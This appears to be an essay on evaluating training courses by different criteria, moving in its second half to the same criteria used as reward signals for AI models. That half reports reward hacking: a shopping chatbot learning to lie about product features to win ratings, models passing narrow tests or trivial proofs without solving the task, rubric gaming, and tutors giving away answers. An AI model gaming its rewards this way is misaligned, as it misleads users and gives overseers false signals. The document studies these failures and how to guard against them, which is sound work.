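The success case method studies the few trainees who got the most from a course and the few who got the least, instead of measuring the average effect. In *The Success Case Method*, Robert Brinkerhoff starts from the observation that nearly every program works for some people and fails for others. Evaluators first decide what success would look like, a step that BetterEvaluation's *Success case method* calls creating an impact model. They then survey the trainees or search company records to find the two groups. Finally, they interview both groups about what they did, what resulted, and what helped or hindered them. Brinkerhoff reports a success only if the evidence would "stand up in court", which means checking it against records and other people's accounts.

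His best example concerns a computer company that trained repair technicians on an expensive simulator. Many never used the training with a client. Interviews showed that managers were sending technicians whose clients didn't have the equipment the simulator covered, while others who needed the training were on a waiting list. The company changed its scheduling but not the course, and the share of technicians who put the training to worthwhile use rose from under 60% to over 90%. A reaction form couldn't have led to this decision, and measuring the average effect would probably have led to the wrong one, because the course would have looked mediocre. The account comes from the method's inventor, but the mistake it describes is plausible.

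Brinkerhoff is less convincing on whether a course caused a success. After a financial company taught its advisers about emotional intelligence, one adviser, Anne, went from managing less than $250,000, the lowest amount in her region, to more than $1.6 million in eight months. When an executive scoffed, Brinkerhoff replied that rejecting the story meant believing that Anne, her manager, her colleagues and the trainer were all lying and that several sets of company records were false. But the executive could have accepted every record and still doubted that the training caused Anne's success. Brinkerhoff's team had surveyed several hundred advisers and was looking for the most dramatic improvements. In a group that large, somebody is likely to have a very good year whatever course they have taken, and someone who starts in last place has more room to improve than most.

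Brinkerhoff says that the method is biased by design and can't give an overall verdict on a program. He also allows evaluators to use the survey to estimate how many people succeeded, but a trial by the US aid agency USAID gives reason to doubt those estimates. In BetterEvaluation's *Lessons from a trial of the Success Case Method*, Liz McGuinness, who advised the team, explains that trainees often reported things they had done as if they were outcomes. The team interviewed three people whose survey answers suggested they had succeeded, but only one had. It couldn't identify any failures. Many supervisors didn't reply, and those who did seemed reluctant to say anything negative about their trainees. Three interviews are too few to estimate an error rate, and most of the participants were answering in a foreign language. But the trainees' and supervisors' answers had the same weaknesses that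 self-reports and supervisors' ratings have elsewhere, and the method depends on both to find its cases.

### A safety course with conflicting results

Evaluators who use several criteria should expect conflicting results. Aguinis and Kraiger describe research on crew resource management, which trains aircrews, and more recently medical teams, to communicate and make decisions together. In a review of 28 studies, trainees reacted well to the training, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed. In one medical study, trainees communicated often and were well aware of the situation, but they had trouble diagnosing the problem and nobody took charge.

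Suppose 30 warehouse employees take the hazardous-materials course now and another 30 will take it in six months. The company collects three measures.

| Measure | Trained | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Said at the end of the course that they would be able to use the procedure at work | 12 of 30 | not asked |
| Labeled and stored five containers correctly in a demonstration | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
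| Containers labeled correctly in unannounced checks three months later | 116 of 200 | 110 of 200 |

The course looks very successful in the demonstration, but the difference on the checks is just 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. The course may have a modest benefit, but one far smaller than the difference in the demonstration.

Averaging the three measures would be a mistake, because they measure different things. The company wants correct labels on ordinary days, so the checks are the test of whether the course worked, and they show that it didn't. The demonstration covers the same task, so it rules out bad teaching, the most obvious explanation. The usefulness ratings suggest another explanation. Most trainees thought on the last day that they wouldn't be able to use the procedure, and they may have known something about the warehouse that the trainer didn't.

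The evaluator could use Brinkerhoff's approach and talk to the few trained employees whose containers are nearly always right. Suppose they all work for a shift leader who sets aside ten minutes for labeling. The company should then keep the course as it is, give half of the other shifts the same ten minutes, and check the shelves again before training anyone else. If labeling doesn't improve on the shifts that got the extra time, lack of time wasn't the problem.

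If the company instead mainly wanted employees to be able to relabel containers correctly in an emergency, the demonstration would be the criterion that counts, and the company could reasonably decide from the same figures to train everyone at once.

### What liking ratings are still good for

Trainees' liking ratings can help catch problems they can see, such as a trainer who arrives late, unreadable slides, or a simulator that keeps crashing. Thalheimer includes this in a list of legitimate uses adapted from Brinkerhoff, along with giving instructors feedback, improving a pilot program, and letting frustrated trainees vent. He finds written comments especially valuable. He also warns that a course with low marks may be very good, so a bad rating is a reason for someone to spend an afternoon sitting in on the course, not a reason to cancel it.

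The ratings may also help predict whether people will come back, as Alliger and colleagues suggest, though they didn't measure this. The nearest evidence is research cited by Aguinis and Kraiger that links people's reactions to earlier courses with their motivation before the next one. In a study of 420 hotel managers, those who were more motivated beforehand also liked the course more and scored higher on knowledge afterward. Disliking one course could therefore reduce people's motivation for the next and how much they learn from it. But the same pattern would appear if some people were keener on training in general, and none of this research shows how well a rating predicts who will return.

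These uses all become less reliable if the trainer's job depends on the score. Baldwin and colleagues repeat an argument from Steven Kerr's 1975 essay on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Trainees often enjoy a course but are likely to be less satisfied when the trainer turns to the harder task of applying it at work. A trainer judged only on how much trainees like the course has little reason to discuss how to apply it.

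## The same criteria as reward signals for AI

Most of the criteria in the training literature have a counterpart that developers can use to reward an AI model. Each counterpart corrects a flaw in immediate approval as a reward signal, but the model can exploit each one in a different way.

| Criterion for a course | Counterpart for AI | What it corrects | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
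| The same questions months later | Hindsight ratings, from real or simulated consequences | Judging an answer before anyone has used it | Do harm that the rater never discovers |
| Skill demonstration | Running a program's tests or checking a proof | Wrong answers that look right | Pass the check without doing the task |
| Observer with a checklist | Rubrics, and experts with time to check | Vague impressions and missed errors | Satisfy the wording of each item |
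| Results for the organization | Profit or another result at the end of a long task | Sensible-looking steps that add up badly | Push losses past the date of measurement |
| Test without help after the course | What the user can do later without the AI | Help that only feels like learning | Prepare the user for that test and nothing else |

### Rating an answer after seeing what came of it

A customer asks a store's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution. None does, but the chatbot says two do. The customer is pleased, rates the chat highly and buys one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that a chatbot trained on ratings given at this point learned to make such claims. As training went on, satisfaction rose while customers' purchases got worse.

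Their remedy is to train on hindsight ratings from simulated customers:

1. A language model plays a customer, asks the chatbot about three products, and buys one or none.
2. The same language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. Knowing this, the simulated customer compares two conversations and picks the better one.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these preference labels in the usual way.

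The researchers made 11,000 labels for each of three tasks: shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on courses. The method works because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can change that by lying. A lie can still persuade the customer to buy a particular television, but it doesn't change the simulated consequences of owning that television, provided the conversation stays out of the simulator's prompt.

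Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two chatbots to shop for a product that had to have a certain feature. Participants rated the chat, learned whether their purchase had the feature, and rated the chat again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
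| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The average of −0.16 means customers of the first chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. A store that compared the chatbots by immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference.

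Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the other one. How well approval tracks true utility therefore depends partly on the model people are rating, so a developer who has confirmed the correlation on an honest model can't assume it will hold for the next one.

The shopping task is an easy case for hindsight. Participants weren't choosing products for themselves, and one fact from the store's listing was enough to tell whether they had chosen well. It would be much harder to simulate how a change of career works out over five years, and a model could learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. Customers who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so a chatbot would receive little penalty for wrongly talking them out of a suitable television.

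Real users can rate conversations in hindsight, but collecting those ratings is slow. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots. It prompted them again when they opened an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. In two weeks it recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

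The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among five qualities (p = .045), and with so few people it is weak evidence of a general pattern. The study is more useful for estimating what it would take to collect such data. At about nine pairs of ratings per person, a company would need some 3,700 people for two weeks to collect 33,000 pairs, matching the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. The participants earned $40 to $100 each, so this would cost roughly $150,000 to $370,000, less than the smaller labeling contract that Lambert describes.

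So money may not be the main obstacle. Over two thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework, and two days is too soon to judge most important advice. People can also act on only one answer, so a real hindsight rating usually covers a single answer, which brings back the problem of generous raters. Even in hindsight, METR's programmers still misjudged whether AI had saved them time.

### Checks that a computer can run

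Some tasks can be graded without anyone's opinion. A developer can reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, a math answer that matches the known solution, or a formal proof that is accepted by a proof checker, which is software that verifies every step. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. The model writes many attempts, the computer marks each one right or wrong regardless of how charming or confident it sounds, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely.

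A reward is only as reliable as the check that determines it. A program that gives the right output for 80% of possible inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 64% of the time, but it will pass 34 only about once in 2,000 tries. Real tests are seldom random. Programmers tend to test short lists and small positive numbers, so a model can earn a high reward by writing programs that handle those and little else, as Wen and colleagues' model did when two simple tests decided its reward.

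Proof checkers are much harder to fool, because they reject an argument with a gap however persuasive it is. But they only confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone carelessly translates a problem into formal language and two of the assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them. A model can then collect the reward with a few trivial lines that don't solve the original problem. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the formal statement, though not necessarily the proof.

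### Results at the end of a long task

Some results are easy to check but arrive late. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents a simulated produce wholesaler that a language model runs for 90 days. If the model lets the shelves run empty, the records don't show the sales it lost. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant may order less weeks later.

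Of 16 leading models, only three earned more on average than a fixed rule for buying stock. Many saw a problem without fixing it, like the foreman who knew all the principles but didn't practice them. In 323 simulated quarters where poor deliveries drove customers away, the models wrote down the connection 69 times, but they also protected all their customers within three days only 12 times. A judge who read only the models' notes would have overrated them.

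The researchers first trained a model on a daily proxy, how well it restocked individual items. The daily scores rose but the 90-day profit fell, because each day's decisions affect later days. Small orders incur delivery fees, fresh produce ages, and cash spent on lettuce today can't buy tomatoes tomorrow.

They then based the reward on final profit. They took a recorded run by another model, restored the business to its state on a morning between days 60 and 85, and had the model in training play out the rest of the quarter four times. An attempt earned a reward if it ended with more profit than the recorded run. All four attempts had the same history and the same later chance events, so market luck couldn't explain why one beat another.

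Even the scale of the reward mattered. When the researchers used dollars directly as the reward, a run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. This lowered the average so much that the other runs from the same morning looked like successes, including some that earned over $3,000 less than the recorded run. The share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%.

The trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter on a business not used in training, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

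Bansal and colleagues also had to keep the model from improving its last-day results at the expense of the next quarter. In the accounts, they write off stock that will spoil before it sells and deduct the losses they expect from customers who have cut their orders. A real company would face the same problem, but it couldn't replay a quarter four times to see which decisions helped.

### Rubrics and expert judges

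When a computer can't check the result, developers can still break the judgment into parts. A rubric for answers to a student's algebra question might give 5 points if every statement is correct, 3 if the answer leaves the last step to the student, and 2 if it asks the student to explain something. A correct answer that solves the whole problem without asking the student to explain anything gets 5 out of 10, even if most people would have chosen it.

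*To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), a paper on simulated students, cites research in which weighted criteria like these improved both rewards and the models trained on them. It also cites a finding that errors in the high-scoring range of a reward do the most harm. One reason may be that a well-trained model's answers end up in that range. Once every answer is correct and leaves the last step open, their scores differ only by the 2 points for asking a question, and training will add questions whether or not they have a purpose.

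A rubric can also become useless because every answer meets it. Niousha and colleagues compared two AI tutors that Berkeley used in its programming course in 2024 and 2025, scoring both on eight aspects of teaching. Both had an acceptable tone 100% of the time and sounded natural over 99% of the time, so, as with the Oscar Mayer forms, these scores can't help anyone choose between them. The newer tutor identified the student's mistake slightly more often (98% against 94%). The gap was much larger in the share of the tutor's sentences that influenced the student's next edit, which was 9 to 21 percentage points higher for the newer tutor across five assignments. Different students took the course each year, and following advice isn't the same as learning from it, but a developer with only the rubric would have missed most of this difference.

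Some rubrics are easy to satisfy superficially. Northcutt and colleagues scored tutoring conversations by six rules, such as asking the student to explain something. A tutor got full credit for a rule by following it once in an hour, and the researchers acknowledge that this favors longer conversations and wordier tutors. This scoring does little harm in a comparison of finished models, but a model trained on the score could follow each rule once and then go back to lecturing.

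Models also score much higher when the prompt includes the rubric. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tested several tutors on simulated conversations, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that stated how an AI judge would score them. On rigor, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.48 to 0.92 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.31 to 0.83. A tutor may teach better when told to press for reasons, so these gains aren't necessarily cheating. But no test of learning followed the conversations, and without one we can't tell whether the tutors taught better or only complied better with the rubric.

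Experts with enough time avoid more of the faults of approval. They can run the program, look up the drug dose, and notice that a contract leaves out the penalty clause. With a rubric, they also check for things they might have forgotten. But an expert grading a lesson plan judges it before any student has used it, and although the experts in StudentBench had clear preferences, no matching difference was detected in what students learned. Often the grader is another AI model, and *To Align Long, Plan Short* cites a test in which AI judges and reward models became much less accurate as the conversations or tasks they were judging grew longer.

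### Rewarding a tutor for what the student can do alone

An AI tutor is meant to improve what students can do on their own, so the obvious reward is a student's score on a later test. Training takes thousands of conversations, too many to hold with real students, so researchers use simulated students.

An earlier system rewarded a tutor if a simulated student could solve the same problem after the lesson while still seeing what the tutor had said. The easiest way to earn this reward is to state the answer. Macina and colleagues changed the test so that the student gets a new problem that needs the same method and sees only its own side of the conversation.

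The student is a small language model that makes real mistakes in math. It tries the new problem 16 times with no lesson and 16 times afterward. The reward is the improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the student solves 4 of 16 before the lesson and 10 of 16 after it, the gain is (.625 − .25) / .75, or .50. An AI judge also reads the lesson, and if the tutor made a factual error or gave away the solution, it gets a penalty instead of the reward. The next table shows the results of training a small tutor without some of these features.

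| Reward | Simulated gain | Lessons that gave away the solution | Beat a human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | .25 | 31% | 78% |
| No penalty for errors or giving away solutions | .23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | .23 | 47% | 56% |

The last column comes from a separate scoring model that compared the tutor's replies with those of real teachers. The gains are almost identical, so the test of later performance couldn't distinguish teaching from giving away the solution. This is probably because a simulated student can use a solution copied into its notes on the next problem just as well as one it worked out itself. The exam results in the Turkish school suggest that people often can't. Since giving away the solution didn't harm the simulated student's later performance, the researchers had to forbid it.

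Teaching behaviors that the reward leaves out can also disappear. In the largest tutor, requests that students justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its moves, although they weren't directly rewarded, but requests that students work independently fell to zero. Good teachers gradually withdraw help so that students can solve later problems alone. Each simulated lesson covered only one problem, so withdrawing help had no such benefit during training. Carrell and West's study of professors showed the same risk in judging teaching by the next test students take.

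More realistic simulated students might help. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of many real learners, then adapted each one to a single person. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the same role. They also scored .91 out of 1 for switching to the recommended move after reading a tutor's advice. A higher score counts as better, but a language model wrote the advice in the chess data. There was therefore no record of whether the real player would have followed it, and the simulator may be far easier to teach than the person.

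Human experts rated a chess tutor trained with rewards from one of these simulators higher than one trained with rewards from GPT-5.4. This is promising, but the evaluation again relies on expert approval, which doesn't show whether people who used the tutor got better at chess.

### The LearnLM trial

A trial in schools shows how much the choice of test matters with real students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools who practiced math on the Eedi website. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the site randomly assigned them a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the student saw it.

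| Students who answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, straight afterward | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one further attempt on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors did 26 points better than hints on the same question, but less than 5 points better on the next topic. A model rewarded for results on the same question would get most of its reward for help that doesn't carry over to new material. The second row, which includes the immediate retry, is so close to 100% that it can hardly separate good tutors from very good ones.

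LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The team puts the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%, so its advantage is likely but not established. The result also reflects the work of its supervisors, who changed about a quarter of its messages, most often because of pacing. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had the answer, and some students lost patience. It isn't clear what the students would have learned without the supervisors' changes.

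The trial used students' results on the next topic to evaluate the model, not to train it. A site like Eedi could collect this outcome for every lesson, because its students already work through a sequence of topics and a single question adds little work. Few other products have users who already take a test the following week.

### What a measured outcome costs

StudentBench gives a basis for estimating how many students a developer needs to compare two tutors. Northcutt and colleagues treated 4.09 percentage points as a quarter of a standard deviation in learning gains, so the standard deviation is 16.36 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two tutors at the usual 5% significance level, each tutor needs

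n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

A difference of 2 points would take 2 × 7.85 × 16.36² / 2², or about 1,050 students in each group. A difference of 1 point would take four times as many. Adjusting for students' starting scores would reduce these numbers somewhat.

A single comparison between two tutors with 2,100 students would cost $105,000 at the $50 per session that StudentBench paid. At up to 154 minutes per session, it would also take up to 5,400 hours of the students' time. The actual cost would be higher, because Northcutt and colleagues had to exclude more than a third of their records, for example when students had scored too high or too low on the first test or hadn't made a serious effort. By contrast, about 200 preference labels are enough to detect that people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, and each label takes minutes.

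Training directly on such outcomes would be even harder, because a single student's result is a very noisy measure of how well the tutor teaches. If one tutor's students gain 2 points more on average than another's, a random student of the better tutor will gain more than a random student of the other only 53% of the time. Liking ratings are higher for the better of two employees about as often. But the errors in student results come mostly from chance, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess, so they average out over enough students, unlike the mistakes that labelers share.

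*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that it is hard to turn these outcomes into training signals that arrive often enough to be useful.

### Checking cheap rewards against outcomes

Developers have good reason to combine preference labels, which are cheap but may share a bias, with outcome measures, which are closer to the goal but expensive. They can use labels, or another quick signal, for the thousands of small decisions in training, and measure outcomes occasionally to check whether training on the quick signal still improves them.

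Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. The algorithm estimated each student's progress without waiting for exam results, using signals that were easy to collect, such as how many serious attempts a problem had taken and whether the student asked the chatbot about concepts or only for answers.

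At the end, all the students took a written exam without AI. Among the 770 in the analysis, those whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others. With about 385 students in each group, the margin of error is around 0.14 before any adjustment for earlier performance, so the true benefit could be very small or about twice the estimate. Even so, the exam tested the easily collected signals against an outcome the algorithm had not been optimizing.

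Another approach is to train a model to predict outcomes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that rewards proposals for AI experiments by their predicted results, because running every experiment would cost too much. A small set of experiments that researchers did run anchors the predictions. This is better grounded than asking people which proposal they like, but the system also adds its own predictions to the records it learns from. If it overestimates the results of some kind of proposal, it could keep reinforcing that error until someone runs more of the experiments.

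A developer who already has a reward model can use outcomes to validate it:

1. Choose the outcome in advance, for example an exam without AI one month later, and keep it out of the training data.
2. Pick two versions of the model that the reward model scores very differently. One should be the result of heavy training on that score, since that is where a proxy is most likely to fail.
3. Assign users to the versions at random and compare the average outcomes. It isn't enough to check whether the users who got higher-scoring answers did better, since they may have asked easier questions.
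4. Look separately at groups that might be harmed, such as beginners or people in distress, since an average can hide them.
5. Repeat the test after each major round of training.

With 1,050 students for each version, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.4 points. If the reward model scores the new tutor much higher, but the new tutor's students gain only 0.3 points more, the true difference probably lies between −1.1 and 1.7. The developer then has little reason to expect that raising the reward score further will help students learn. It would make more sense to look for what raised the new tutor's score, such as longer explanations, and remove that from the reward.

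Validation needs far fewer outcomes than training does, because the outcomes are used to judge the reward model as a whole instead of every answer. It also gives the model less opportunity to game the outcome. That protection weakens if the company tests many versions and always keeps the winner. If 12 tutors were equally good and each taught 165 students, the top scorer would land about 2 points above average by luck alone, and the gap between best and worst would be around 4 points, which is close to the gap between the 12 tutors in StudentBench. A company that picks a winner this way should test it again on new students before believing the result.

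The company also has to choose an outcome that users would recognize as a benefit. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes how online platforms found that short-term signals such as clicks often conflict with users' longer-term interests, and turned to measures of long-term value. Most of them chose retention or continued engagement, which can leave problems such as addiction unaddressed or make them worse. By that measure, an AI tutor whose students still needed it every evening a year later would score higher than one whose students had learned enough to stop using it.
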